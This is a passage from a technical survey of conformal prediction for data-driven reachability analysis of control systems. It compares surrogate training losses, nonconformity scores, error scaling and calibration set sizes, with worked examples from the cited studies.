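L₂ = t(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙₖ).

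L₁ keeps t at the 1 − ε quantile of the scores. At ε = 0.05, a small increase in t lowers the loss by 0.95 times that increase for each score above t and raises it by 0.05 times that increase for each score below. With 100 trajectories, the two effects balance when 5 scores are above t and 95 are below, because 5 × 0.95 = 95 × 0.05.

L₂ is the sum of the half-widths twⱼ of the inflation box. It includes the scales wⱼ because, if L₂ were t alone, training could push every score and t towards zero by making all the scales huge, without improving any prediction.

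The network's weights affect the loss only through the scores in L₁. L₂ pushes t and the scales down, which leaves too many scores above t, and L₁ then changes the weights to bring those scores down. The surrogate is therefore tuned to one ε, although the guarantee still holds at any other. A very small ε also leaves little to learn from. At ε = 0.0001, only 4 of 40,000 training trajectories lie above the quantile.

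Hashemi and colleagues compared the two losses on a noisy periodic system with two state components. Each trajectory started in a square with sides of 1 and had 50 steps. They trained two surrogates of the same size on 100,000 trajectories, one with each loss, and computed regions with 95% coverage. The region from the quantile loss was tighter in their plots. On 300,000 new trajectories, the 95% quantile of the summed error bound was also lower with the quantile loss.

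This supports the quantile loss, but some of the gain may come from the error scales alone. The surrogate trained on squared error used scales fixed beforehand, each equal to the largest training error in its component, whereas the other surrogate learned its scales during training. The comparison also covers only one small system, and the paper shows the gain in plots without giving a number. An engineer who already has a surrogate trained on squared error could first improve the scales, which takes much less work than retraining.

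### Limiting the surrogate's sensitivity

A surrogate can fit the data well and still produce a very wide surrogate flowpipe. Large weights that nearly cancel can give good predictions at the sampled starts, but in a set computation with triangles the cancellation is incomplete, and each layer magnifies the excess from the layer before. Hashemi and colleagues warn that the bounds can become trivial. To limit how much the prediction changes with the start, they add a penalty on the Lipschitz constant of F to the training loss. This constant is the smallest number L such that moving the start by a distance d moves the prediction by at most Ld.

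The penalty conflicts with accuracy wherever the real loop is sensitive to its starting state. Suppose a state variable at the horizon is 0 for starts between 0 and 0.8, then rises with a slope of 5 to reach 1 at a start of 1. If the penalty limits the surrogate's slope to 2.5, the best fit starts rising at 0.7 and reaches 0.75, with errors of up to 0.25 in both directions. Inflating the surrogate's range by 0.25 on each side to cover every start gives [−0.25, 1] instead of [0, 1], which is 25% wider. The inflation applies to all starts, although the fit is poor only near the steep part.

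The penalty is worthwhile if it reduces over-approximation by more than it increases inflation. Hashemi and colleagues do not report regions with and without it, so its strength needs tuning for each system. The two widths are easy to measure separately, as the previous section describes. If the exact method is fast enough to use, a strong penalty is less useful because there is no over-approximation to reduce.

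### Surrogates with simpler dynamics

Some surrogates are designed to make the set computation easy. Huang and colleagues fit linear models by least squares instead of training neural networks, so zonotopes give the surrogate flowpipe without over-approximation. For a linear system with 50 time steps, fitting, calibration and set computation together took 0.05 seconds.

For nonlinear systems, a separate affine model (a linear map plus an offset) for each time step replaces the single linear model. Each model only has to be accurate near the states that trajectories reach at that step. The test system had two state components, five time steps, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a square-root term whose strength γ was varied. The table shows how much larger the region at the last step was with a single global linear model than with the per-step models.

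| Strength of the nonlinearity, γ | Volume with the global model, relative to local models |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 67 times |

In two dimensions, a factor of 67 in volume corresponds to sides about eight times as long. The pattern fits the split into noise and model error, since the global model's error is small compared with the noise when the system is almost linear and dominates when the nonlinearity is strong. A better model therefore changes little for an almost linear system. These are small systems with least-squares surrogates, so the factors do not apply to neural surrogates for a quadcopter.

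A Koopman surrogate keeps linear dynamics but applies them to a longer list of coordinates. For example, take the nonlinear system

x₁ → 0.9x₁, x₂ → 0.5x₂ + x₁².

Adding z₃ = x₁² as a third coordinate makes the system exactly linear, because x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ + z₃ and z₃ becomes 0.81z₃. For most systems, no short list of extra coordinates makes the dynamics exactly linear, so the surrogate has to learn a list that makes them approximately linear.

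Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, jointly train an encoder network that computes the new coordinates, a matrix for the linear dynamics, and a decoder network that returns to the original state. The loss penalises the error from encoding and decoding a state without moving it in time, as well as prediction errors over many steps in both the original state and the new coordinates. The model is therefore an iterated surrogate with the multi-step training described above. The controller is linear in the new coordinates and steers the system along a planned reference trajectory.

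The set computation is easier because only the encoder and decoder are nonlinear. Bounding the state at step k takes one pass through the encoder, k linear steps and one pass through the decoder. For a quadcopter with 12 state components over 200 steps, the set computation took 0.5 seconds and the conformal step took 0.18 seconds.

Nath and colleagues also compared their region with one from the 2024 method of Hashemi and colleagues, using a direct surrogate for the same quadcopter. The average logarithm of the volume was −40.66 for the Koopman surrogate and −23.35 for the direct one. If these are natural logarithms, the Koopman region is about four times narrower per state component on average. Nath and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of bounding a direct network tightly over long horizons. But they ran the comparison themselves, and a better-trained direct surrogate or a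 finer partition might have narrowed the gap.

They can also calibrate once for all reference trajectories that their planner produces, so a new flight plan needs no new calibration. A single error bound then has to hold for every plan, which widened the quadcopter's region by a factor of about 1.9 per component, again assuming natural logarithms.

The choice of coordinates can greatly affect the surrogate's accuracy for systems with contact. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Nath and colleagues compared learned coordinates with a standard alternative, all products of up to three state variables. The polynomial model's error in the robot's height was about 2,700 over the first five steps, and the model diverged by the eighth. With the learned coordinates, the error was 0.01 over three full hops. Inflating the reachable set to cover the polynomial model's errors would give a valid region,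 but one too large to be useful.

### Training the controller along with the surrogate

So far, the surrogate has been fitted to a fixed control loop. ReCORS, the method in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, also changes the controller so that the predicted states stay safe even when widened by their error intervals.

The surrogate is a one-step network, iterated over the horizon and trained on weighted squared error. State components that appear in a safety limit get larger weights, and the weight grows as the limit tightens. In the cart-pole task, the pole's angle must stay within ±0.2 and the cart's position within ±2.4. If each limit counts as two linear constraints, the formula gives the angle a weight of (1 + 1/0.2)² = 36, the position a weight of about 2 and the two velocities a weight of 1. Training therefore penalizes errors in the angle most heavily.

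The second network replaces the conformal step during training and predicts an error interval for each state and action. One loss term keeps these intervals small, and another penalises coverage below the target. A smooth curve approximates the yes-or-no test of whether an interval contains the true next state. The controller is trained on reward, these interval losses and the worst predicted safety violation, over a horizon that grows step by step. For the final check, the method discards the learned intervals and runs ordinary conformal prediction on 1,000 new trajectories.

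The experiments covered seven control tasks. On the cart-pole, none of the five competing methods had a useful safety guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the ReCORS controller had one for at least 50 steps. On the drone tasks, two competitors achieved similar guarantees, but only because their drones learned to stay almost in place. ReCORS earned less reward than some competitors on several tasks, but those competitors had much weaker guarantees.

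The final check uses 2,000 starts, a miss probability of 0.1 per trajectory and a further allowance of 0.05 for the sampling of starts. With these values, the formula gives a safety probability of at most 83%, even if every start passes. Its proof also assumes that the conformal bound covers 90% of trajectories from each start, whereas conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over starts. Subtracting the miss probability instead of multiplying by 0.9 fixes this, because it needs only the average guarantee, and it still gives about 83% when all starts pass.

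In two ReCORS ablations, on a drone and on a simulated car, removing the safety weights lowered the verified safety, so it helped to concentrate accuracy on the components that matter for the requirement. Training the one-step network on the coverage term as well as on squared error made the results worse. That coverage term acts on single steps, whereas the quantile loss of Hashemi and colleagues acts on the worst error over a whole trajectory, so the two findings do not conflict. Still, adding a conformal objective to the surrogate's loss does not guarantee a tighter result, and plain squared error is worth keeping as a baseline.

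## Choosing the nonconformity score

Any nonconformity score gives a valid region if it is fixed before calibration. The score affects the region's size and shape, because the error set E contains exactly the errors whose score is at most q. With a poor score, the region can be hundreds of times larger than necessary at the same coverage.

### From a bound per component to a single score

In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues calibrated each of the nK error components separately and combined the results with the union bound. The probability that at least one component exceeds its bound is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. To keep this sum at ε, they allowed each component a miss probability of only ε′ = ε/(nK).

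Such a small miss probability requires a lot of data, because the threshold is finite only if ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε′)⌉ ≤ L, which means L ≥ 1/ε′ − 1. The 2024 quadcopter task has 12 state components, 100 steps and ε = 0.0001. Each of the 1,200 errors is therefore allowed a miss probability ε′ of one in 12 million, so the calibration set needs 11,999,999 trajectories. Generating them at the speed of the 2023 simulations would take about 23 hours. The 2024 paper by Hashemi and colleagues gives a requirement of 24 million because its formula, (2 − ε′)/ε′, allows a full extra unit for rounding up.

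The score from step 5 of the procedure, R = max |eⱼ|/wⱼ, needs only one threshold, so ε does not have to be divided. The minimum is then 1/0.0001 − 1 = 9,999 trajectories, which take just over a minute to simulate. The 2023 quadcopter study had 40,000 trajectories, but would have needed 59,999 to set a separate finite threshold for each of its 600 components at ε = 0.01. With the maximum score, 99 would have been enough for a finite threshold.

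The reduction in width depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose all 600 errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and ε = 0.05. The union bound gives each component a half-width of 3.93. If the errors are independent, the maximum score also gives 3.93, so it requires less calibration data but does not narrow the region. If all 600 errors are always equal, the half-width falls to 1.96. Real prediction errors lie between these extremes. Errors at neighbouring steps share most of their accumulated noise, so they are usually strongly correlated.

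Heavy tails widen the gap. With 20 time steps and ε = 0.05, the union bound replaces the 95% quantile of each error with the 99.75% quantile. For a Gaussian error, this raises the bound by 54%, from 1.96 to 3.02. For a much heavier-tailed Student-t error with three degrees of freedom, it raises the bound from 3.2 to 9.5.

The maximum score comes from *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which compared it with the union bound on two forecasting tasks. One network predicted the paths of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, and another predicted the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps. The target coverage was 95%, and the results were averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Coverage with the maximum score was 95.6% for the pedestrians and 95.3% for the jet, compared with 99.5% and 99.3%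 with the union bound. The maximum score gave smaller regions in both tasks, and the improvement was greater for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to longer tails in the pedestrian errors, and the quantiles they plot support that explanation.

The union bound does have the advantage of giving each component its own threshold, so there are no scales wⱼ to choose. With a single threshold, the result depends heavily on these scales.

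### Setting the scales

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of removing the scales by setting every wⱼ to 1. Their linear test system had five state components, with a noise standard deviation of 0.10 in one and 0.005 in the other four. Without the scales, the region at the last step was 554 times as large (the median over 1,000 calibration draws). The noisy component largely determined the threshold, which gave the four quiet components the same half-width as the noisy one. A factor of 554 corresponds to making the region about five times as wide in each quiet component.

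Without scales, the result also depends on the units. If we measured a drone's altitude in centimetres instead of metres, its errors would be 100 times as large and dominate the score. The same problem arises if the score combines all components of a state into one distance. Cleaveland and colleagues use the Euclidean distance at each step, which needs only one weight per step. This is sensible for a pedestrian's position on a plane, but for a quadcopter it would combine metres with radians, so Hashemi and colleagues give every component its own scale.

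There are several ways to choose the scales, but only their ratios matter, because doubling every scale halves every score and therefore q, which leaves the inflated set unchanged.

**Largest training error.** This method sets wⱼ to the largest |eⱼ| on the training set. It takes one pass over the data, and Hashemi and colleagues went back to using it in 2025. Its weakness is that a single trajectory determines each scale. With 40,000 Gaussian errors, the largest one typically varies by about 6% from one training set to another, while the standard deviation varies by only about 0.4%.

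**Standard deviation.** Huang and colleagues divide each error by its standard deviation over the training trajectories, separately for every component and time step. This is more stable but doesn't account for differences between the tails. Suppose two errors both have standard deviation 1, but one never exceeds 3 while the other reaches 10 in 0.5% of flights. At ε = 0.001, the threshold must be about 10, so the first error's bound is more than three times as wide as necessary. Dividing by the largest training errors instead would avoid this.

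**Joint training.** The quantile loss described in the previous section learns the scales together with the network.

**A closed-form update.** Hashemi and colleagues tighten the trained scales afterwards with a formula. They simulate another set of trajectories, separate from the calibration set, and compute each trajectory's score Rᵢ with the old scales. If eᵢⱼ is the error of trajectory i in component j, the new scale is

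wⱼ′ = maxᵢ |eᵢⱼ|/Rᵢ.

The new scale for component j is the smallest one that does not raise the score of any trajectory in the set. For example, suppose both old scales are 1 and three trajectories have the absolute errors (0.8, 0.3), (1.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.2). The first component determines all three scores, which are 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5. Dividing the second component's errors by these scores gives 0.375, 0.5 and 0.4, so its new scale is the largest ratio, 0.5. All three scores stay the same, but the error box is half as wide in the second component.

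The update keeps a component's scale if that component determined the score of at least one trajectory in the extra set, and shrinks it otherwise. The benefit therefore declines as the extra set grows, because more components determine at least one score. Even trajectories with scores too low to affect the threshold can prevent a scale from shrinking. If the extra set is too small, the new scales can be too tight, and calibration then raises q for all components. The guarantee holds whatever the size of the extra set, as long as the calibration scores use the new scales.

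For the quadcopter, the update used 2,000 trajectories and took 29 seconds. On the Van der Pol oscillator, Hashemi and colleagues computed a region with 99.99% coverage with and without the update. Their plot shows a looser region without it, but they don't quantify the difference.

**Linear complementarity programming.** Cleaveland and colleagues set aside part of the calibration data to find the weights αₜ = 1/wₜ that minimise the 1 − ε quantile of the scores. The weights must sum to 1, since otherwise they could all shrink to zero. The quantile is itself the solution of a minimisation problem, with the same asymmetric loss used in the quantile training of surrogates, so they replace this inner problem with its optimality conditions. These conditions are linear except for complementarity constraints, which apply to pairs of non-negative variables and require at least one variable in each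 pair to be zero. Standard solvers can handle these constraints.

An exact encoding of the maximum also needs a binary variable for every step of every trajectory, to mark the step with the largest weighted error. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that leaving these variables out does not change the optimal value. With 50 trajectories and 20 steps, the optimization took 0.21 seconds on average without them and 0.53 seconds with them.

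In one run of the pedestrian task, the weights fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.012 at the last, so the allowed error was about 18 times as large at the end as at the start. With equal weights, the larger errors at late steps would have determined the threshold, and the first step would have had the same radius as the last.

However, this objective minimises the harmonic mean of the radii rather than the total size of the region. The radius at step t is rₜ = q/αₜ and the weights sum to 1, so the sum of all 1/rₜ equals 1/q, and reducing q reduces the harmonic mean. This favours steps where the error is already small. For example, radii of 0.9 and 15 have a lower harmonic mean than radii of 1 and 10, although their sum is much larger. Minimising the sum of the radii, as the quantile loss does, is better for someone who cares about the late steps.

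Data used to choose the weights cannot also be used to set the threshold. On the F-16 task, Cleaveland and colleagues divided 1,000 trajectories between the two steps. When they used 400 instead of 100 for the weights, the regions became slightly smaller, but the standard deviation of the measured coverage rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points. An engineer with a simulator can avoid this trade-off by generating a separate set of trajectories for the weights.

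### Recentring and rotating the errors

If the score is the maximum of the scaled errors, E is always a box centred on zero with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Real errors may be centred elsewhere and spread along a slanted direction. In PCA-DDReach, Hashemi and colleagues shift and rotate the box to fit the errors, using principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions along which the errors are uncorrelated.

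The method works on one time segment at a time. It computes the mean error ē and the covariance matrix of the training errors, and takes the eigenvectors of this matrix, v₁, v₂ and so on, as new axes. It then measures each trajectory's error along these axes, starting from ē:

rⱼ = vⱼ · (e − ē).

The score is the largest |rⱼ|/ωⱼ over all axes and segments, where ωⱼ is the largest |rⱼ| on the training set. The error set is a box with centre ē and generators qωⱼvⱼ, so it is still a zonotope and can be added to the surrogate flowpipe as before.

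Recentring helps when the surrogate is biased. If an error ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, a symmetric interval around zero must be 1.0 wide to cover the whole range, while one centred on 0.2 need only be 0.6 wide. Recentring adds the mean error to every prediction. A surrogate trained on squared error should gain little from this, because fitting the offsets in its last layer already moves the mean training error towards zero. Training on the quantile loss does not move the mean error towards zero in this way.

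Rotation has a less obvious drawback. If two Gaussian errors have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the new axes are the diagonals. The sum direction (1, 1)/√2 has variance 1.9, and the difference direction (1, −1)/√2 has variance 0.1. With ε = 0.05 and standard deviations as scales, both boxes in the table below contain 95% of the errors, as does the ellipse, which is discussed below.

| Error set | Half-width in each coordinate | Half-width of the difference e₁ − e₂ | Area |
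|---|---|---|---|
| Upright box | 2.1 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| Rotated box | 2.7 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Ellipse | 2.4 | 1.1 | 8.2 |

The rotated box has about half the area of the upright one but is 27% wider in each coordinate, because its long side runs diagonally and its corners stick out. The upright box is therefore better for a requirement on one coordinate, such as a minimum altitude, but the rotated box is four times as tight for a requirement on a difference, such as the gap between two cars whose position errors rise and fall together. The safety requirement should determine the choice of axes, since a region with a smaller volume can still be worse for a particular requirement.

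The possible loss grows with the number of components. In 12 dimensions, a rotated cube can be up to √12 ≈ 3.5 times as wide in one coordinate as an upright cube of the same size. The axes also depend on the units, because a component with large numerical values dominates the covariance matrix. Dividing each error by its standard deviation before computing the axes removes this dependence.

PCA-DDReach changed both the surrogate and the score, so its narrower quadcopter bounds do not show how much rotation helps. Hashemi and colleagues credit both changes and give no ratio of volumes or widths. Their plots show single coordinates, in which rotation can widen the bounds, so much of the gain may come from the surrogates. A fair test of the rotation would apply both scores to the same surrogate and calibration set.

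### Ellipsoids and reduced error spaces

The ellipse in the table comes from the score √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2025) attributes this score to Messoudi and colleagues. The score does not depend on the units, and for Gaussian errors it gives the set with the smallest possible volume.

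An ellipsoidal score is a poor choice for checking a minimum altitude over a long flight, because a high-dimensional ellipsoid can have a small volume and still be very wide in individual coordinates. For 600 Gaussian errors and 95% coverage, the ellipsoid extends 25.7 standard deviations in every coordinate, whatever the correlations, while an axis-aligned box needs to extend at most 3.93. The sum of an ellipsoid and a star set is also not a star set in general, so the final region would have to be enclosed in another set.

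Gray and colleagues handle high-dimensional errors by first reducing their dimension. They developed the method for surrogates that predict whole functions, such as the solution of a partial differential equation on a fine grid. A trajectory of 600 numbers is a similar kind of output.

The method begins with a singular value decomposition of the error vectors, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation. It encloses the errors in these directions in a zonotope Z and chooses a point p where the data are dense. Shrinking Z towards p gives a nested family of zonotopes,

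Z(λ) = p + λ(Z − p), for λ between 0 and 1.

Gray and colleagues present this as a way to build the sets directly, without a nonconformity score, but the smallest λ for which Z(λ) contains an error serves as one. It is 0 at p and 1 on the boundary of Z. If p is not the centre of Z, the sets extend further from p on one side than on the other, which suits skewed errors.

The method then bounds the discarded directions with a box, combines this box with the zonotope, and maps the result back to the full space. The combination is again a zonotope, and the map is linear, so this step adds no over-approximation. Without the box, the error set would be flat in the discarded directions, and nearly every real error would lie outside it.

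Anyone adapting the method to flowpipes should calibrate the box together with the zonotope. A new error exceeds the largest of N earlier ones in any one discarded direction with probability 1/(N + 1), but there may be hundreds of these directions, so the chance of exceeding the box in at least one can be much higher. One solution is to include them in the same maximum score. The decomposition, Z and p should be computed from trajectories that are not used to set the threshold.

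A reduced space can take advantage of correlations over time. In the one-component system sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + wₖ with independent noise and a perfect surrogate, the prediction error after k steps is the sum of k disturbances, so consecutive errors differ by only one disturbance. Over 50 steps, the first five of the 50 principal directions account for about 96% of the error variance. The PCA-DDReach experiments did not use these correlations, because each segment was a single time step and the rotation only used correlations between state components at that step. Longer segments would include correlations over time, but the larger covariance matrix would need more training trajectories.

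### Spending the miss probability on the requirement

A symmetric bound also covers errors that cannot violate the requirement. If the only requirement is that the drone stays above the ground, the bound does not need to cover flights higher than predicted or the surrogate's errors in yaw angle.

The simplest remedy is to leave irrelevant errors out of the score. In the earlier example with 600 independent Gaussian errors and ε = 0.05, every component needed a half-width of 3.93. Including only the 50 altitude errors reduces this to 3.28. Including only altitude errors in the downward direction reduces it further to 3.08, but the guarantee then covers only the lower altitude bound. If an engineer repeats this for several requirements, each guarantee has its own miss probability, and a joint guarantee needs the union bound again.

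When errors in both directions matter but are skewed, the score can scale positive and negative errors separately. Let uⱼ and lⱼ be the usual sizes of positive and negative errors in component j. The score is the largest value across components of eⱼ/uⱼ where eⱼ is positive and −eⱼ/lⱼ where it is negative. The error set is then a box that runs from −qlⱼ to quⱼ in component j, which is a zonotope with a shifted centre.

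*Multi-step reachability with asymmetric conformal prediction for safety-critical autonomous systems* (Chaabra, 2025), a thesis at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, uses separate conformal quantiles for the lower and upper errors. The method is meant for use while the system is running. It repeatedly rolls the surrogate forward from the current state over a limited horizon and scales the margins with errors collected at each number of steps ahead. This is intended to warn controllers earlier and widen the margins only in the directions where errors are large. Quantiles calibrated separately for each side and each step need the union bound or a joint score like the one above to cover a whole trajectory at the same level.

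Using separate quantiles can tighten one side of an interval but loosen the other. Suppose the error is an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted down by 1, so that it has mean zero, a minimum of −1 and a long upper tail. A symmetric 95% interval is [−2.0, 2.0]. Allowing 2.5% of misses on each side gives [−0.97, 2.69], which is 8% narrower overall but raises the upper limit by 0.69. Allowing all 5% on the upper side gives [−1, 2.0], which is a quarter narrower than the symmetric interval and has the same upper limit. Dividing ε equally between the two sides is a poor default for skewed errors, especially if the long tail points towards the unsafe set.

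### Open-loop error, one-step residual or distance to the flowpipe

So far, the error has been the difference between the true trajectory and a prediction made from its start. Huang and colleagues call this the open-loop error and compare it with two alternatives on their five-component linear system.

The one-step residual is the difference between the true next state and the surrogate's prediction from the true current state. The distance score is the smallest q for which the surrogate flowpipe, inflated by q, contains the trajectory. The table gives the volume of the region at the fifth and final step, relative to the volume obtained with the open-loop score.

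| What the score measures | Relative volume |
|---|---|
| Open-loop error | 1 |
| One-step residual | 11 |
| Distance to the surrogate flowpipe | 0.17 |

The one-step residual gives a larger region because it adds an error box at every step. The factor of 11 corresponds to about 1.6 times the width per component after five steps, and the gap can grow with the horizon. Suppose the noise wₖ in the system sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + wₖ has a standard deviation of 0.05. To cover all 50 residuals with 95% probability, each box needs a half-width of 0.164, and the 50 boxes add up to 8.2. The open-loop error at step 50 has a standard deviation of 0.35, so even the union bound gives a half-width of 1.2. In the damped system with a = 0.8, the half-width is 0.82 with the one-step residual and 0.27 with the open-loop error.

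The distance score is never larger than the open-loop score, because the prediction from the trajectory's own start is one point of the surrogate flowpipe, and another point may be closer. In the earlier toy case, the trajectory that starts at 1.5 has an open-loop score of 2 but a distance score of 0, because it coincides with the surrogate's prediction from another start. For the trajectory that starts at 1.4, the score falls from 1 to 0.72. Using the distance score therefore lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged.

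Huang and colleagues compute the distance separately at each time step, which can lower the score further. In the toy case, both trajectories stay within the surrogate's range at each step, so both would score 0. This score suits requirements that apply to each step separately, but the resulting region does not restrict how the state at one step relates to the state at the next.

How much the distance score shrinks the region depends on how much room the surrogate flowpipe already provides. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the initial set and the inputs spread the predictions much more than the noise spread the errors, so most trajectories stayed well inside the flowpipe. With the open-loop score, 98.0% of new trajectories had a score of at most q, but all of them (100.00% after rounding) lay in the region. With the distance score, a trajectory lies in the region exactly when its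 score is at most q, and the coverage was 98.2%. The region is smaller because this score removes the unused coverage. Both 98.0% and 98.2% exceed the 95% target because the thresholds included a margin for random variation in the calibration sample.

For the same reason, the distance score partly offsets over-approximation. A larger surrogate flowpipe contains more of the calibration trajectories, so the threshold falls, whereas with the open-loop score any excess from the triangle method adds to the inflation in full. The threshold cannot fall below zero, so the region is never smaller than the surrogate flowpipe.

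The distance score takes more computation than an open-loop score, which needs one prediction and a subtraction. It needs a linear program for every time step of every calibration trajectory, so 20,000 quadcopter trajectories of 100 steps require two million linear programs, and more if the flowpipe is a union of 64 stars. The distance score also depends on where trajectories run within the surrogate flowpipe, so it can lose coverage when the controller or the distribution of initial states changes. In the linear setting of Huang and colleagues, the open-loop score depends on the controller and that distribution only through the model error, which makes it the safer choice if the controller may change after calibration.

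## Choosing the number of calibration trajectories

The calibration set must be large enough for a finite threshold to exist. Beyond that minimum, its size determines how much the result varies with which trajectories happen to be sampled. With one score per trajectory, the required size does not depend on the horizon or the number of state components.

### The smallest usable set

As in the previous section, q is finite only if p = ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ is at most L, which means

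L ≥ (1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.05 the minimum is 19 trajectories, and q is then the largest score.

Adding a few calibration trajectories can widen the region. At ε = 0.05, q is the largest score for every L from 19 to 38, and the largest of 38 scores tends to be higher than the largest of 19. At L = 39, q becomes the second-largest score. Small calibration sets therefore work best when (L + 1)ε is a whole number, as it is for L = 19, 39 and 59.

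Hashemi and colleagues' 2023 method needs far more calibration data because its union bound replaces ε with ε/(nK). The table compares the sizes of the calibration sets in their three studies with the minimum required at ε = 0.01, the value used in their plots.

| | Cruise control | Quadcopter | Laub-Loomis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted numbers, nK | 300 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Trajectories needed at ε = 0.01 | 29,999 | 59,999 | 139,999 |
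| Trajectories used | 40,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Smallest ε the set supports | 0.0075 | 0.015 | 0.00875 |

The quadcopter study appears to use too few calibration trajectories to satisfy its own theorem at ε = 0.01, where the rule requires the 40,001st smallest error and there are only 40,000. A program that uses the largest error in each component instead would still return a finite region, but the theorem would then guarantee only 98.5% coverage. The study's other nine values of ε, from 0.02 to 0.10, are large enough to avoid this problem. All three calibration sets are too small under the group's own stricter formula, which requires about twice as many trajectories.

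The true coverage of the quadcopter region may well exceed 99%, because the union bound ignores the correlation between errors, but the theorem does not guarantee coverage that high.

### How far one threshold can fall short

The marginal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one set, and the threshold computed from it may give coverage above or below 1 − ε.

If the trajectories are independent and the scores are continuous, the coverage of q follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and L + 1 − p. This is because the probabilities that a new score is no larger than each calibration score are L independent, uniform values between 0 and 1, and the coverage of q is the p-th smallest of them. The distribution has mean p/(L + 1) and variance roughly ε(1 − ε)/L, and it does not depend on the surrogate or the system. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal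 Prediction* (2024) proves that when scores can tie, coverage is at least as favourable as a Beta law with mean 1 − ε.

The chance of a shortfall follows from a binomial formula. Let

B(k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (L choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴸ⁻ⁱ,

which is the probability that at most k of the L scores lie above the true 1 − ε quantile. The threshold has L − p scores above it, so its coverage falls below 1 − ε with probability B(L − p). For L = 100 and ε = 0.05, p is 96 and B(4) is 43.6%.

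More data makes the shortfalls smaller but no rarer, as the table shows for ε = 0.05.

| L | Chance that coverage is below 95% | Coverage exceeded in 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 91.1% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 93.8% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 94.6% |

When ε is very small, coverage can fall well short of 1 − ε even with a large calibration set. The 2024 quadcopter study by Hashemi and colleagues used L = 20,000 and ε = 0.0001. The threshold is then the second-largest score, and its coverage has a 41% chance of falling below 99.99%. For one in twenty calibration sets, the miss probability is at least 2.4 times ε.

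The number of calibration trajectories, L, needed for a tight guarantee depends on ε. The standard deviation of the miss probability, as a fraction of ε, is about 1/√(εL), where εL is the expected number of scores above the true quantile. Keeping this fraction to 10% takes εL = 100, or a million trajectories at ε = 0.0001. The paper remarks that 10,000 trajectories give tight guarantees for any ε, because the variance of the coverage is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. That corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points, which is small compared with ε = 0.05 but 50 times as large as ε = 0.0001. With 10,000 trajectories, the actual standard deviation at ε = 0.0001 is about 0.01 percentage points, which is as large as ε.

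In the study's own test, 99.99% of 300,000 new trajectories had a score of at most q. Because this figure is rounded, the observed miss rate could be anywhere between 0.005% and 0.015%, so the figure does not show whether the threshold fell short. The group checked 10,000 trajectories against the region itself and all were inside, which is consistent with set coverage being at least as large as score coverage.

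### A guarantee for the threshold actually computed

A training-conditional guarantee covers the one threshold in hand. It allows a small probability η that the calibration draw was so unlucky that coverage is below 1 − ε. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction achieves this without any change except a higher threshold. The rule has two steps:

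1. Find the largest k with B(k) ≤ η.
2. Take the (k + 1)-th largest calibration score as q.

This works because the coverage of the (k + 1)-th largest score falls below 1 − ε with probability at most B(k). The scores must be independent, as they are when they come from separate simulation runs. The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability.

The rule gives a finite threshold only if B(0) = (1 − ε)ᴸ ≤ η, which means

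L ≥ ln η / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = η = 0.05, the minimum is 59 trajectories. At L = 100, B(1) is 3.7% and B(2) is 11.8%, so k = 1 and the threshold is the second-largest score, whereas the marginal rule would take the fifth-largest. From L = 59 to L = 92, the threshold is the largest score, so an engineer with 59 trajectories should either stop there or continue to 93.

For η = 0.05, the minimum is about 3/ε, three times the marginal minimum. At ε = 0.0001, it is 29,956 trajectories. The 2024 quadcopter study used 20,000, which is too few. Even using the largest score as the threshold would give only 86.5% confidence. The 30,000 trajectories in the Van der Pol study are just enough, again with the largest score as the threshold.

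Making η much smaller requires comparatively few additional trajectories because L grows only with the logarithm of 1/η. At ε = 0.05, reducing η from 0.05 to one in a billion raises the minimum L from 59 to 405.

Vovk also gives a simpler recipe, which runs the marginal rule with ε reduced by √(ln(1/η)/(2L)). It is valid, but for ε = η = 0.05 it needs 639 trajectories where the exact rule needs 59, and for ε = 0.0001 it needs about 150 million instead of 29,956. Statistical software computes the binomial sum directly, so there is little reason to use the approximation. The exact rule also follows from the classical theory of tolerance limits, which Vovk traces to Samuel Wilks in 1941.

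Huang and colleagues tested both rules on their linear system with five state components. They drew 1,000 calibration sets of 100 trajectories each and measured each threshold's coverage on a million new trajectories. Coverage fell below 95% for 44.2% of calibration sets with the marginal rule and 3.7% with the training-conditional rule, close to the theoretical 43.6% and 3.7%. When they extended the horizon from 5 to 50 steps, the rate for the training-conditional rule was 3.5%.

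The higher threshold makes the region larger. The table shows the increase in volume at the last time step for ε = η = 0.05.

| L | Marginal rule takes | Training-conditional rule takes | Extra volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3rd-largest score | largest score | 39% |
| 100 | 5th-largest | 2nd-largest | 27% |
| 1,000 | 50th-largest | 39th-largest | 6% |
| 5,000 | 250th-largest | 225th-largest | 3% |

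In five dimensions, 27% more volume corresponds to about 5% more width per component. The same widening in all 12 components of a quadcopter state would increase the volume by 77%. These percentages also depend on how much of the region comes from inflation, because the threshold does not affect the surrogate flowpipe.

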